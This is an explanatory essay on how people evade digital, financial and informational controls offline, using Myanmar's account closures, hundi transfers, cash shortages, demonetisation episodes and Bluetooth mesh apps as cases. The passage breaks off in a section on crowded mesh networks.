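# Offline evasion of digital, financial and informational control, and whether such control needs physical enforcement

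## What is non-physical coercion, and what would it mean to escape it offline?

Non-physical coercion is pressure that a ruler applies through accounts, networks, identity systems or information, without detaining, searching or striking anyone. The ruler may be an elected government, a military junta or an armed group that holds some territory. People often respond with offline evasion, which means moving an activity off the systems the ruler uses to watch or block it. A shopkeeper whose payment app stops working takes banknotes, and a family that loses phone service sends a cousin by motorbike with a message. The two main questions are whether people can always evade control this way and whether a ruler can stop them without physical enforcement.

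### Kinds of control

Digital control restricts people's internet or phone connection. After protests against a new constitution broke out in Togo in June 2025, the authorities made the internet almost unusably slow from 9 a.m. to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the yearly survey by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, counts this as an internet shutdown, a deliberate cut or severe slowing of internet or phone service ordered by an authority. A stricter tool is the allowlist, which blocks everything except approved services or users.

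Financial control acts on a person's money. Suppose a government orders a bank to freeze the account of a woman who gave to a strike fund. No officer comes near her, but she cannot withdraw her wages when they arrive, and her rent is still due.

Informational control acts on what people can read, hear and publish. China has for years blocked Google, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp, and their domestic replacements comply with state censorship, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). Political scientists often define this category broadly. Talgatova (2026), reviewing research on how autocrats rule, counts both news censorship and attacks on dissident voices as information control. The three kinds of control overlap. Blocking Facebook uses digital means to control information, and for traders who sell there, it is financial control too.

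Physical enforcement is searching, seizing, detaining or using violence, whether people or machines do it. Enforcers are the police, soldiers, militia and officials who carry it out. Scholars of repression disagree about how much the distinction between physical and non-physical coercion matters. Steinberg, Loyle and Carugati, in *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace*, define state repression as actual or threatened physical violence that imposes costs on a target and deters activity the government finds threatening. They treat digital repression as a newer form that can support physical repression. For example, data that the Chinese state gathered on the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-west, helped it to find and detain large numbers of them. Earl, Maher and Pan, in *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, define repression more broadly, as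 whatever raises the costs of activism, so a frozen account would qualify by itself. The broad definition suits a study of how governments hinder activists, but a study of whether account freezes work without physical enforcement has to separate physical from non-physical repression.

Threats of physical enforcement are hard to classify as physical or non-physical coercion. After its war with Israel in June 2025, Iran made it a crime to buy, sell, import or use unauthorised internet tools such as Starlink, a satellite internet service, with punishments including confiscation, prison and possibly death. A woman who leaves her Starlink terminal in its box because of that law has not met an enforcer, but the law frightens her only because she believes one might come. This kind of threat therefore belongs with physical enforcement, and can greatly extend its effect. Mahon and Walker (2025), in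 *Russia's Digital Repression Landscape*, find that digital and traditional repression have converged in Russia, and that covert physical coercion deters remarkably well because people remember the Soviet era. Where people have such memories, a government may need to make few arrests.

### How common shutdowns are

Of these measures, internet shutdowns are the best documented year by year. Rosson and Anthonio document at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India had 65, together about half of the total. Conflict triggered 125 shutdowns, and protest or political instability triggered 64. Seventy-five were still in effect at the start of 2026.

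Access Now counts any deliberate disruption that lasts more than an hour, and it treats a series of cuts that result from one decision as one shutdown. Iraq's six exam-season shutdowns in 2025 therefore represent 36 nationwide cuts and another 16 in the Kurdistan region. The total includes slowed connections and blocks on platforms where people message one another (94 such blocks in 2025), but excludes blocks on news sites, which Access Now regards as another kind of censorship. A platform block that lasts for years is counted once each year. The total also includes some physical acts, such as airstrikes that cut cables and soldiers confiscating satellite terminals. Because it includes these acts and excludes frozen bank accounts, it is a poor measure of non-physical coercion.

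The count of internet shutdowns is also too low. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* reports that the Russian authorities appear to have cut connections hundreds or thousands of times in 2025, mostly citing drone attacks, but the database so far holds 20 Russian entries, three of them in Ukraine. In Myanmar, the junta has probably imposed hundreds of local cuts that nobody could verify. China's figure, by contrast, is low because its permanent censorship, surveillance and domestic network leave the authorities with less need for shutdowns, so a country can have a low count because control is already tight.

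Other published totals come from older editions or different counting rules. TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* reported 296 shutdowns for 2024, before Access Now added cases it had learned of later. UN Geneva (2026) gives at least 300 shutdowns in more than 54 countries "over the last two years", but this looks like the total for a single year, since York (2026), in *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, gives 304 in 54 countries for 2024 alone. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic (2026), in *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests*, count 271 for 2025, perhaps because they include only shutdowns that governments ordered.

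Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* summarises the Internet Society's separate tracker, which recorded 916 events in 61 countries over those seven years. The tracker lists 59 exam shutdowns for 2025 where Rosson and Anthonio count 11, and much of that gap probably comes from the rule about bundling cuts together. Of the events it recorded, 70.8% lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days, while the blocks on particular services that remain active have a median age of more than 900 days. Most people can get through a lost day with some cash and patience, but they have to organise their lives around a block that lasts for years.

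### Ways off the system

The simplest way to pay outside the system is cash, which settles a payment immediately and leaves no entry in a bank's records. Getting cash can be expensive. The percentage people lose when they turn an electronic balance into banknotes is called the cash-out premium. Barter, the direct exchange of goods or work, needs no money, but each side has to want what the other offers. Hundi, known elsewhere as hawala, is informal money transfer through brokers who pay out locally and settle among themselves later.

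In a mesh network, phones or radios pass messages directly to one another with no tower or server. Many designs add store-and-forward, in which a device keeps a message and passes it on when it next comes within range of another device. Satellite links connect a terminal on the ground to the internet without using the national network. Their users are still online, but this counts as evasion because they have left the systems that the ruler controls. Couriers carry letters, banknotes or memory sticks by hand. Most of these methods depend on informal groups of relatives, neighbours and friends, who organise through personal trust and keep no account or register for anyone to close.

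Nearly all offline substitutes are worse than what they replace. An activist in Myanmar, quoted by Rosson and Anthonio, describes how villagers without internet send someone by motorbike over rough roads in a war zone to fetch help for a sick person, and how the help may come too late. Such burdens are called friction, meaning cost, delay or inconvenience that deters most people without making an act impossible. Friction may be enough for a ruler who only wants to thin out a crowd or slow down a rumour.

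### The argument that control needs force

The case for thinking that non-physical coercion must in the end rest on force runs as follows.

1. Control through a system reaches people only while they use that system.
2. People can move what matters to them off it.
3. Only physical enforcement can then reach them.
4. Physical enforcement at scale needs loyal people or robots.
5. So a ruler who cannot count on people must wait for robots.

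If the first four steps are sound, robots are the binding constraint on such a ruler, meaning the missing input that determines how soon something can happen, whatever else is available. But every step has a weak point, and some steps are weaker than others.

Step 1 fits surveillance and filtering well, because a filter on a chat service cannot affect a conversation in a kitchen. It fits exclusion badly. When a bank closes a customer's account, being off the system is what harms her, and the harm lasts for as long as her landlord and employer stay on it.

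The argument therefore depends on step 2, which in turn depends on what "what matters" covers. Conversation is easy to move offline. A wage paid only by bank transfer, a passport, a hospital record or a university place is harder to move, because each exists as an entry in somebody's database. People can do without some of these for a while, but it seems unlikely that many can do without all of them for years.

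There are exceptions to step 3. In 2025 the authorities in Chad cut off Starlink in two refugee camps for three days by suddenly demanding permit fees. It was the camps' only internet service, and no one had to seize any dishes. Iran jammed satellite connections in January 2026. In both cases a state remotely broke a link that ran outside its national network. Myanmar fits the step better. Armed actors there, including the junta's opponents, imposed eight satellite shutdowns in 2025 by closing Starlink cafés, arresting owners and confiscating equipment. Jamming also can't stop neighbours from swapping a bag of rice. Step 3 probably holds for activities that use no signal and need no permit, and is less certain for others.

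Steinberg and colleagues lend some support to step 4. On their account, effective repression requires a state to identify a threat, have the expertise to deal with it, make its agents obey, and have physical infrastructure that keeps the cost bearable. No amount of data replaces obedient agents. The weak point is the phrase "at scale". If a handful of well-chosen arrests keeps a million people on the approved app, the ruler needs only a small loyal squad, and most rulers can find one.

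Step 5 adds the assumption that the ruler cannot tolerate whatever evasion remains. If one person in ten trades in cash and passes notes while the other nine comply, the ruler may have no reason to send anyone to stop the tenth.

The argument matters now because AI may automate the desk work of control before it automates physical enforcement. Software can run accounts, apply filters and monitor what people write, and Steinberg and colleagues observe that AI can significantly lower the cost of picking out threats from large amounts of data. Arresting someone still requires a physical presence. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar points out that large undertakings have so far needed large human workforces, who had to be convinced that the aim was good or at least acceptable. She argues that AI workforces could remove that need, in the extreme case through a coup using automated military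 systems. Before such systems exist, there could be a period of unknown length in which a ruler has automated the desk work of repression but still depends on police and soldiers for the rest. If the five steps hold, that dependence gives people some protection in the meantime, though they have less than they might think if step 3 or step 4 fails.

### What counts as escape

People who disagree about whether control can be escaped often mean different things by "escape". Personal escape, the weakest sense, means that one person avoids one measure, for example by getting a message out or buying medicine with borrowed cash. Communal escape means that a whole community keeps living and trading, perhaps more poorly, for as long as the pressure lasts. Political escape means that an opposition can still organise well enough to threaten the ruler's position.

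During Tanzania's election in October 2025, the government imposed a five-day nationwide blackout while its forces attacked people in streets, shops and homes. The Tanzanian activist Maria Sarungi, whose account Rosson and Anthonio include, says thousands died. Citizens filmed what they saw, and she and others got the footage out to the world in small batches during the shutdown. This was a brave and successful personal escape, but it did not stop the crackdown. The footage mattered most after the blackout, as evidence of what the forces had done.

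Communities can escape such control to varying degrees, usually with drawbacks. In 2025 Thai authorities twice ordered internet, phone lines and electricity cut off for people just across the border in Myanmar, to hurt the cybercrime compounds there. The compounds switched to Starlink and their own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a steep markup. Only residents who could pay got electricity again, and the criminals gained a new source of income.

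Political escape does not have to begin with evasion. On 4 September 2025 Nepal banned 26 social media platforms that had failed to register with the government. Mass protests followed and soon also targeted corruption and the state of the economy. Security forces used lethal force against the protesters, and the unrest reportedly left more than 75 people dead and more than 2,000 injured. The government lifted the ban on 8 September, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. The protesters won in the street despite the ban and the lethal force, and offline messaging plays no part in Rosson and Anthonio's account of how they did it.

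Steps 1 and 2 describe individuals evading a system, which directly establishes personal escape at most. But step 5 is about what a ruler must do, and a ruler has little reason to wait for anything unless political escape is a real prospect. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to explain how small evasions add up to a threat, and who would make that happen.

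## How do people pay and trade when their accounts are closed?

Paying people outside official systems is harder than communicating outside them, because the recipient must be willing to accept the payment. A shopkeeper whose bank account is closed can still restock if her supplier accepts banknotes, goods or a money broker's promise to pay. Whether he accepts these depends on what he can do with them afterwards, which depends in turn on what other people will accept.

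### Cash

A cash payment is complete once the notes change hands, and neither side needs a phone signal or the other's name. A bank can see a customer withdraw notes and may see a shop deposit them later, but it cannot see who held them in between.

People who want to pay in cash first have to get hold of notes, which can be difficult. A market trader takes them in every day, but a teacher whose salary goes into an account needs a cash machine, a branch or an agent who will exchange her balance for notes. Any of these can refuse her, cap the amount or record her name. Someone also has to carry the notes to where the payment is due, past thieves and soldiers' checkpoints.

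### Barter

Barter depends on luck. A farmer with only rice to offer for a phone repair must find a repairer who wants rice at that moment, in roughly the quantity offered. If the repairer wants cooking oil, the farmer must first swap rice for oil. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this problem in 1875 as the need for a double coincidence of wants.

A second problem is that without money, every pair of goods has its own exchange rate, so a market with *n* goods has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 rates. With 100 goods, that makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. If everyone quotes prices in one of the goods, such as rice, only 99 rates are needed. A village trading ten goods can manage with 45 rates instead of nine, but a city trades too many goods to keep track of a rate for every pair.

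People who barter for long therefore tend to settle on one good as money or keep tabs. A tab lets the farmer have his phone today and deliver rice at harvest, but only if the repairer trusts him and expects to see him again. Barter and tabs are almost invisible to a bank or a censor, but they are little use for paying a hospital in another city.

### Hundi

Hundi moves value over a distance. Suppose Thida works in Thailand and wants to send 10,000 baht to her mother in central Myanmar. At an invented rate of 100 kyat (Myanmar's currency) to the baht, that is 1,000,000 kyat.

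1. Thida gives a broker in Thailand 10,000 baht in notes. He charges 2% and gives her a code number.
2. He sends the code and the sum due, 980,000 kyat, to a partner in her mother's town.
3. Thida phones the code through to her mother, who repeats it to the partner and leaves with 980,000 kyat from the partner's own drawer.
4. The Thai broker now owes his partner 990,000 kyat, which is the payout plus half of the fee.
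5. A week later a pharmacist in the town needs 9,000 baht to pay a Thai supplier. He gives the partner 900,000 kyat, and the Thai broker pays the supplier. Leaving aside the fee on this second transfer, the brokers' debt falls to 90,000 kyat, which they carry forward.

Only messages have crossed the border, and the pharmacist's cash has replaced most of what the mother's payment took from the drawer. The partner paid out before anyone had paid her, so the system needs trust between brokers. It also needs a stock of cash and a way to send messages, which can be as simple as a phone call or a slip of paper carried by a courier. It works best when money flows both ways. If everyone in a town receives money and nobody sends it, the broker there runs out of cash.

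If every step of a transfer is in cash, banks have no record of it. The phone company can see that the two brokers are often in touch, and a censor who reads their messages finds a number and a sum. But many transfers go through a bank at some point. International Crisis Group's *Crowdfunding a War* (2022), a study of how Myanmar's resistance is funded, describes senders abroad who ask the hundi agent to deposit the payout in a local bank account, from which the recipient passes it on in small amounts. This hides the original sender but gives the authorities an account to close. Since mid-2025, according to Shan Herald's *Telecom scams trigger concerns over bank account security*, people who run transfer services between Myanmar and other countries have increasingly lost their bank accounts over suspected links to scam gangs, in some cases without knowing of any link.

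### Myanmar: from empty cash machines to closed wallets

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. In April, lawmakers elected in 2020 formed a shadow government, the National Unity Government (NUG). It has armed some of the hundreds of groups now fighting the junta and has loose ties with many more.

Cash ran short almost immediately after the 2021 coup in Myanmar, as bank workers went on strike and most private banks closed for months. When branches reopened, the junta limited withdrawals to 2 million kyat a week for individuals (about $1,000 at the time) and 20 million for organisations. International Crisis Group found that the junta set these limits partly to keep money from the resistance, and that people struggled to withdraw even these amounts without paying a broker a commission. By August 2021, cash machine withdrawals were capped at around $120 and fewer than 100 machines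 held notes on any given day, according to a New York Times report cited in Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar Junta Targets Mobile Banking in Bid to Cut Off Opposition*.

People turned to mobile wallets (accounts held on a phone) such as KBZPay and Wave Money because cash was short, although wallet payments can be traced and cash can't. A senior bank manager told Radio Free Asia that a week after the coup the junta ordered private banks to send the Central Bank details of deposits and withdrawals every day at 4 p.m. Opposition groups were posting their account numbers on Facebook to ask for donations, so the authorities could read the numbers, order the banks to close the accounts and look up who had paid in.

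In August 2021 the NUG launched a lottery whose tickets people could buy by phone. The Central Bank's deputy head threatened buyers with charges under anti-terrorism law. The NUG's finance minister replied that with hundreds of thousands of transfers a day, nobody could identify the ones for the lottery. He had a point, but the junta did not have to find everyone to scare people. In February 2022 a court gave two teenage girls seven years in prison for donating 5,000 kyat a month, about $2.50, to someone who was helping people displaced by the war. International Crisis Group, which reports the case, says such repression made many people wary of using banks at all.

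The junta then set out to tie each wallet to a person. Central Bank of Myanmar's *Know Your Customer and Customer Due Diligence* (2022), a letter to wallet providers dated 15 August 2022, required a national identity card and a live photograph for every new account. Agents who send or pay out money had to record both parties' names, the reason for the transfer and a picture of the customer. Holders of the largest accounts, called level 3, needed a certificate of residence from their village administrator and a police certificate that they were free of crime. These accounts allow transfers above 5 million kyat, about $1,600 at the time. Frontier Myanmar's *Junta weaponises digital banking transition to starve resistance funding* (2022) points out that someone in hiding cannot collect the papers. The rule works without arrests mainly because applicants fear being arrested.

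Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar shutters 700 mobile bank accounts suspected of funding anti-junta forces* counted at least 721 closures in May 2023. A bank official told its reporters that staff separately watch accounts that make at least ten transactions a day or transfer 2 million kyat or more. These criteria cover busy online shops as well as fundraisers. A Yangon man who sold goods online lost access to nearly 2 million kyat. The year before, a clothes seller interviewed by Frontier Myanmar lost more than 4 million kyat when KBZ Bank closed her wallet, citing multiple transactions. BNI's *Mobile payment accounts suspended for donations to flood victims* reports that KBZPay suspended some people who had sent money to victims of severe September floods.

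The closures hurt the resistance. A fighter in Sagaing, in the north-west, told Frontier Myanmar that his group had lost most of its accounts and the donations in them, which had delayed all its missions. Fighters responded by opening accounts in the names of relatives and friends, and some groups took money only from people they knew. An NUG worker in Thailand switched to a friend's wallet, but the bank closed that too. These people still used the payment system under other people's names, and a ruler can close such accounts remotely as soon as he finds them.

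### NUGPay

The NUG also tried to build its own system, launching a phone app called NUGPay as a pilot in June 2022. The user gives ordinary money to an agent, who arranges for the NUG to issue the same value in "digital kyat" to the user's account. The user can then send it by scanning a code, without revealing a phone or bank account number.

Frontier Myanmar reported 5,000 NUGPay accounts by 2 August 2022, in a pilot open to 10,000. The junta could trace the payments if it learned who was behind each entry on the blockchain, the shared digital ledger that records them, although Frontier said that the blockchain makes tracing impossible. An agent, a seized phone or a leak could reveal users' identities. When data leaked from a school affiliated with the NUG in 2022, the authorities arrested its founder and dozens of teachers. The junta has outlawed NUGPay, so having the app on a phone can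 lead to arrest, and pro-military channels on the messaging service Telegram have often reported arrests of users, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar’s shadow government sets up crypto bank to block money flow*.

By December 2022 NUGPay had fewer than 20,000 users and had issued 5 billion kyat, about $1.6 million. International Crisis Group found that most of them used it just to donate, because hardly any shops accepted digital kyat. *Digital governance in exile* (Kyaw Lwin and Myat Su Thwe, 2025) still lists NUGPay among the NUG's services, along with an online bank, but names security threats and public fear of digital tools among the obstacles to using them. The state's rival scheme is much bigger. State media claim more than 24 million users and 420,000 merchants for a national payment code in the year to January 2026 (Myanmar Digital News, 2026). A payment system is worth joining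 when the people you want to pay already use it, so a government that can put its code in every shop has a large advantage.

### Crowdfunding and the return of hundi

The resistance did much better with donations from abroad. International Crisis Group estimates that anti-military groups may have raised hundreds of millions of dollars between the coup and the end of 2022, mostly online and mainly from Myanmar people living in other countries. By June 2022 the NUG had sold $38 million of bonds and $7 million of shares in junta leader Min Aung Hlaing's Yangon house, which buyers could claim only if the revolution won. Its defence ministry had received another $44 million in gifts. Activists raised almost $200,000 more from a mobile game.

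The money then had to get into the country. Some came as cryptocurrency, which people trying to move their savings out of Myanmar bought for cash, but most came by hundi. Indian moneylenders had probably brought the practice in the nineteenth century, and before the coup mobile wallets had nearly replaced it for transfers within the country. The junta's withdrawal limits and forced conversion of foreign currency at a poor official rate revived it by driving ordinary businesses to the brokers. In areas without internet, where wallets don't work, hundi became the main way to send money.

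This mixture of customers protects the fundraisers. International Crisis Group concluded that a crackdown on hundi would disrupt the whole business sector, including the military's own interests. The junta would need informants to find the resistance's transfers among the rest, and it did not have a network of spies among the fundraisers. A bank official told Crisis Group that the authorities were "just pushing people toward the underground economy".

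Donations from inside the country were more fragile. A representative of the Chinland Defence Force, a resistance group in the west, said that donations had fallen by half in just over a year. Fear of prosecution, poverty and doubt about victory all contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the controls caused. Many groups came to rely on villagers for food, which does not pass through banks.

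Since 2024 the junta has drawn money back from the brokers by requiring citizens working abroad to send home 25% of their income through official channels. Minfin's *М'янма перетворила трудових емігрантів на джерело валюти* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg reporting, puts these remittances at $5.6 billion in 2025, up from $670 million in 2022. It also cites a World Bank figure of only $2.1 billion for the 2024–25 financial year. The two figures probably measure different things, but the World Bank also found a steep rise. Workers who don't comply may have trouble renewing their passports, which cash and hundi can't replace, and a migrant without a valid passport may lose her job.

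Even so, hundi offers a better exchange rate. In 2026 the authorities raised the official remittance rate from 3,600 to 4,600 kyat per dollar, while the market rate passed 5,400, according to *ဒီလိုပုံနှင့် မိုးကြီးချုပ်ရင်*, an article by the independent Myanmar broadcaster DVB. At those rates, a worker who sends $100 officially loses about 80,000 kyat, or 15%. In late August the Central Bank reportedly told providers to block the use of Myanmar's wallets from abroad. Migrants quoted in DMG's *Severe impacts loom if Myanmar digital payment systems blocked abroad* (2026) feared that other channels would raise their fees.

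### The price of a banknote in 2026

Cash is still scarce in areas the army controls. Residents can withdraw only 1 million kyat, a money transfer agent told Mon News (2026), and people buy gold instead of depositing savings. To get larger sums, people use businesses that charge a fee to swap cash, which the same article puts at 2% in one place and at about 0.2% in another. BNI's *Irregular bank cash withdrawals disrupt rubber trading operations* reports that private banks deny officially restricting withdrawals, but that some rubber buyers have stopped trading for lack of notes.

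The cash shortage is worse in Arakan State, also called Rakhine, on the west coast. The Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, has taken 14 townships there since it attacked the junta's forces in November 2023, and every bank branch in them has shut. Families live largely on money from relatives in Thailand, Malaysia and China, which reaches them as a wallet balance. Few sellers accept wallets, so families have to exchange the balance for cash with an agent. The agents pay out notes but take few in, as happens in hundi towns where people receive money but rarely send it.

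The resulting cash-out premium has risen fast. Hundreds of the merchant accounts that agents rely on stopped working after KBZ Bank upgraded its system on 11 June 2026. Fees rose from between 2.5% and 3.5% to around 5%, according to DMG's *Mobile wallet suspensions trigger cash shortage, rising withdrawal fees in Arakan State* (2026). By early August they were 6% in Kyauktaw, 7% in Rathedaung and up to 10% in Buthidaung, according to DMG's *Mobile money withdrawal fees continue to soar in Arakan State* (2026). DVB gives a figure of 9% across the 14 townships, at which a family receiving 1 million kyat would lose 90,000.

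Agents say they earn little from this because they have to buy the notes at inflated prices. Traders used to bring notes back from India, but the monsoon closed the roads, and the Arakan Army's ban on departures by people of conscription age keeps many traders at home. A rumour that Starlink might soon stop working in the state worsened the shortage, because residents rushed to withdraw their savings.

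Premiums vary considerably over short distances. In neighbouring Chin State, Chin World's *Chin Townships Face Banknote Shortage* found fees of up to 10% in Paletwa, where there were often no notes at any price. In Kanpetlet, which resistance forces took in December 2024, the fee was about 3% because the town is close to another in a region with more cash. People with no agents nearby also have to travel. Some residents of Arakan have gone to the state capital, Sittwe, and waited overnight for agents who had run out of notes, according to BNI's *Wave Money agents face cash shortages, with customers left waiting for funds*.

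These townships don't fit well with the claim that escape works until an enforcer arrives. The junta cannot send police to Kyauktaw, but a bank in Yangon can disable an agent's account there. It is unclear whether anyone ordered the June freeze, though the authorities routinely block high-value accounts. A remote decision can therefore take money from people in territory the army has lost, because they rely on digital wallets to get cash.

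### When the state withdraws its own notes

A deeper weakness of cash is that the state issues it and can print too much. Myanmar's authorities plan to borrow more than 2 trillion kyat from the Central Bank to cover the budget deficit, which, as DVB points out, amounts to printing new notes. bne IntelliNews' *Myanmar's banks buckle under junta rule* reports that the kyat has lost three-quarters of its value under the junta. A farmer in a resistance village who keeps his kyat savings in a tin has lost the same share of their value as anyone else, even if no official knows about them.

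A government can also stop supplying notes to a region. According to Narinjara's *AA-Controlled Areas in Arakan State Struggle with Cash Shortage*, new notes no longer reach the Arakan Army's territory, so the group's political wing has urged people to accept worn and damaged ones and to report anyone who refuses, even though the group is fighting the government that issues the currency.

A government can also cancel banknotes. On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86% of the currency by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. The aims included catching untaxed wealth and cutting off money for terrorism. People could deposit old notes until 30 December, but the presses could not print replacements quickly, and the authorities rationed withdrawals until March 2017.

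Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Gita Gopinath and two co-authors measured the damage in *Cash and the Economy* (2020) by comparing Indian districts that received new notes early with districts that received them much later. They argue that the timing had little to do with local business conditions. Because official statistics miss much of the cash economy, they used satellite images of night-time lights and surveys of employment. Districts with less new cash did worse, and people there took up cards and electronic wallets faster. The economists estimate that national output and employment in the last quarter of 2016 were about 2 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, and that the effect faded over the next few months. Comparing districts misses any harm that hit all of them equally, so the national estimate depends on assumptions about how the local effects add up.

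Two points of output in one quarter is a large loss, but small compared with losing 86% of the cash by value. Indians evidently found ways round the shortage. Some shops gave credit to customers they knew, and many people put off purchases. Others sold old notes at a discount to someone who could still bank them. The measure did force hidden cash into view in one sense, since its holders had to bring it to a bank or lose it, and over 99% of the cancelled notes came back. This embarrassed the government, which had expected the owners of illicit cash to be too frightened to bank it.

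Nigeria's cash shortage was less planned and ended differently. In October 2022 the central bank announced new designs for the 200-, 500- and 1,000-naira notes and gave people until 31 January 2023, later extended to 10 February, to hand in the old ones. Far too few new notes appeared, and currency in circulation fell from about 3 trillion naira at the end of 2022 to under 1 trillion in February, by the central bank's own figures. People queued overnight at cash machines. In some places, agents with card terminals charged 20% or more for notes, well above the highest premiums in Arakan. Many Nigerians switched to bank transfers, but the networks were overloaded and payments failed or hung for hours, much as card payments did in Iran when the authorities cut the internet in January 2026.

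Crowds attacked banks in several Nigerian cities, and state governments took the federal government to the Supreme Court. On 3 March the court ruled that the old notes would stay valid until the end of the year, and the worst of the shortage eased over the following weeks. Annual economic growth slowed from 3.5% to 2.3% that quarter, and the national statistics office blamed the shortage for much of the slowdown. Nigerians could not evade the measure for long, and it ended because the court and an angry public forced the government to give way.

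Both episodes lasted months, and both hurt the government's supporters along with its opponents. Cancelling notes therefore works poorly against a minority, since no central bank can void only the notes that dissidents hold. In Myanmar, the military ruler Ne Win cancelled the 25-, 35- and 75-kyat notes without compensation in September 1987. Students protested at once, and a national uprising followed in 1988, though it had other causes too. A government can more easily target a rebel region by cutting off its supply of notes, and can keep doing so for years.

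People can avoid a currency issuer's control by switching currencies. Savers in Myanmar are moving into dollars, Thai baht and gold. The Arakan Army's political wing plans its own bank, and merchants told DVB that it may adopt the Indian rupee alongside the kyat. Using the rupee would free residents from decisions made by Myanmar's central bank, but people would still have to carry the notes from India over the same muddy roads.

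### Which kind of escape

Individuals often find ways around financial controls. A migrant can nearly always get some money to her mother, and a fundraiser who loses one wallet can usually receive cash by another route. The main exceptions are people without trusted contacts and people like the two students from Dawei, who were imprisoned for small donations.

The evidence also supports the idea that communities can escape financial control together, but with serious drawbacks. Arakan's townships have gone more than two years without a bank and still trade. They use worn notes issued by the junta and wallets that the junta's banks can freeze, and the premium falls hardest on families who depend on money from abroad. The townships are less independent than the phrase "off the system" suggests, though more independent than the junta wanted them to be.

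The evidence is weakest for political escape. Crowdfunding and hundi kept Myanmar's resistance armed while the junta tried to bankrupt it. Account closures alone did not break the movement, which matters for the argument that control needs force. But International Crisis Group judged in 2022 that the sums were nowhere near enough to threaten the army's hold on national power. *Sustaining Funding for Myanmar's Spring Revolution* (Abuza, 2023) reports that the NUG claimed to have raised $100 million by the end of 2022 and spent more than 80% of it on the war. The army's official budget for the following financial year was $2.7 billion. Ethnic armed groups that have held territory for decades get most of their income from taxes and trade there, so control of land paid for their fighting. Newer groups that depend on donations have had to fight for land on a fraction of the army's budget.

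## How well can phones pass messages without a network?

People with the right app can carry a stranger's message without knowing it, whereas cash and hundi work only if somebody accepts them. Several apps link phones into a mesh network over Bluetooth, a short-range radio, and protesters in many countries have installed them when they lost the internet or expected to. How well these apps work depends mainly on how many people nearby use the same one and how much traffic their phones can handle.

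### How a message travels

Suppose Asha wants to tell Bilal, at the far end of a crowded square, that the police have closed the north gate. Neither has a signal, but both have the same mesh app, and so do some of the strangers between them.

1. Each phone regularly sends out a short radio beacon that identifies it as a user of the app. Phones that hear the beacon can connect.
2. Asha's phone encrypts her message so that only Bilal's phone can read it, then copies it to the phones it has connected to.
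3. Those phones copy it to others within their own range. Each transfer is called a hop.
4. If nobody new is in range, store-and-forward lets a phone pass the message on later, when its owner walks near another user.
5. Bilal's phone tries to decrypt every message that reaches it, and succeeds with this one.
6. Phones delete the message when it reaches a time limit or has made too many hops.

Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released the free app Bitchat in July 2025. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic (2025) explain in *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* that it delivers a private message directly when the recipient is in range and otherwise spreads copies through other people's phones. At launch, a message could make up to seven hops. If each hop covered 20 metres, the message could travel 140 metres, and it would go further only if somebody carried it.

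People can carry messages on their phones because the phones need only a short time in range to exchange them. Kamali and Barradas (2025) tested two cheap Android phones for *Anix*, their design for an anonymous mesh app. The phones took about 1.8 seconds to find each other and connect, and 11.6 seconds to exchange roughly 1,300 kilobytes. Two people who walk past each other in opposite directions at normal speed, with phones that reach 20 metres, stay in range for about 14 seconds, just long enough to swap that much data, or some 5,000 short texts. People in passing cars are usually out of range before their phones can connect.

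### How many people need the app

If too few people have the app, their phones form small groups with no link between them. Mathematicians study this problem by scattering points at random on a flat surface and joining every pair within a fixed distance. The clusters stay small until the points have about 4.5 neighbours on average. At this point, called the percolation threshold, one cluster grows to span the whole surface.

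A phone with a range of 20 metres covers a circle of π × 20² ≈ 1,257 square metres. For phones to have an average of 4.5 neighbours, there must be one phone with the app for every 279 square metres. In a crowd with one person per square metre, about 0.4% of people need the app. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, or one per 100 square metres, about 36% need it.

The range matters a great deal, because the area covered grows with its square.

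| Range of each phone | Share needed in a crowd (1 person per m²) | Share needed in a city (10,000 people per km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.4% | 143% (impossible) |
| 20 m | 0.4% | 36% |
| 50 m | 0.06% | 6% |

With a range of 10 metres, phones in a city of this density could not form one network even if everybody had the app, though those in a crowd at a demonstration easily could.

At the threshold, many phones also remain outside the large cluster. To connect nearly all of them, each phone needs, on average, a number of neighbours close to the natural logarithm of the number of phones. For 10,000 phones that is about 9.2, which doubles the shares needed at 20 metres to 0.7% of the crowd and 73% of the city.

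The model leaves out several obstacles to building a mesh. Walls and human bodies weaken the signal. People gather in homes and offices, on different floors, so whole streets may have no phones within range. A phone can hold only a handful of Bluetooth connections at once, and phone makers limit what apps can do in the background. Movement helps, because a person who walks from one group of connected phones to another carries messages with her. A city with 5% of people on the app can therefore still pass messages between groups, but only as fast as people travel.

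Longer-range radios can reduce the number of users needed. LoRa is a slow, long-range radio standard that works through a small device paired with a phone. Khamaisi, Kamer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Technical Capability and User Accessibility*, tested ten such devices in Zürich. On the best setting, with one device relaying, 92% of packets (small chunks of data) reached a receiver 1.27 kilometres from the sender. The other three settings reached between 281 and 786 metres and lost 41% to 59% of packets. By the formula above, radios with a range of one kilometre would need only about 1.4 users per square kilometre. But people have to buy the devices before they need them, and the radios are too slow for much beyond short texts.

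### Why a dense crowd jams

A packed crowd has the opposite problem, with far more phones in range than the mesh needs. If a tenth of the people in the crowd above had the app, each phone would have about 125 neighbours, and how the phones share messages would matter more than whether they can connect.

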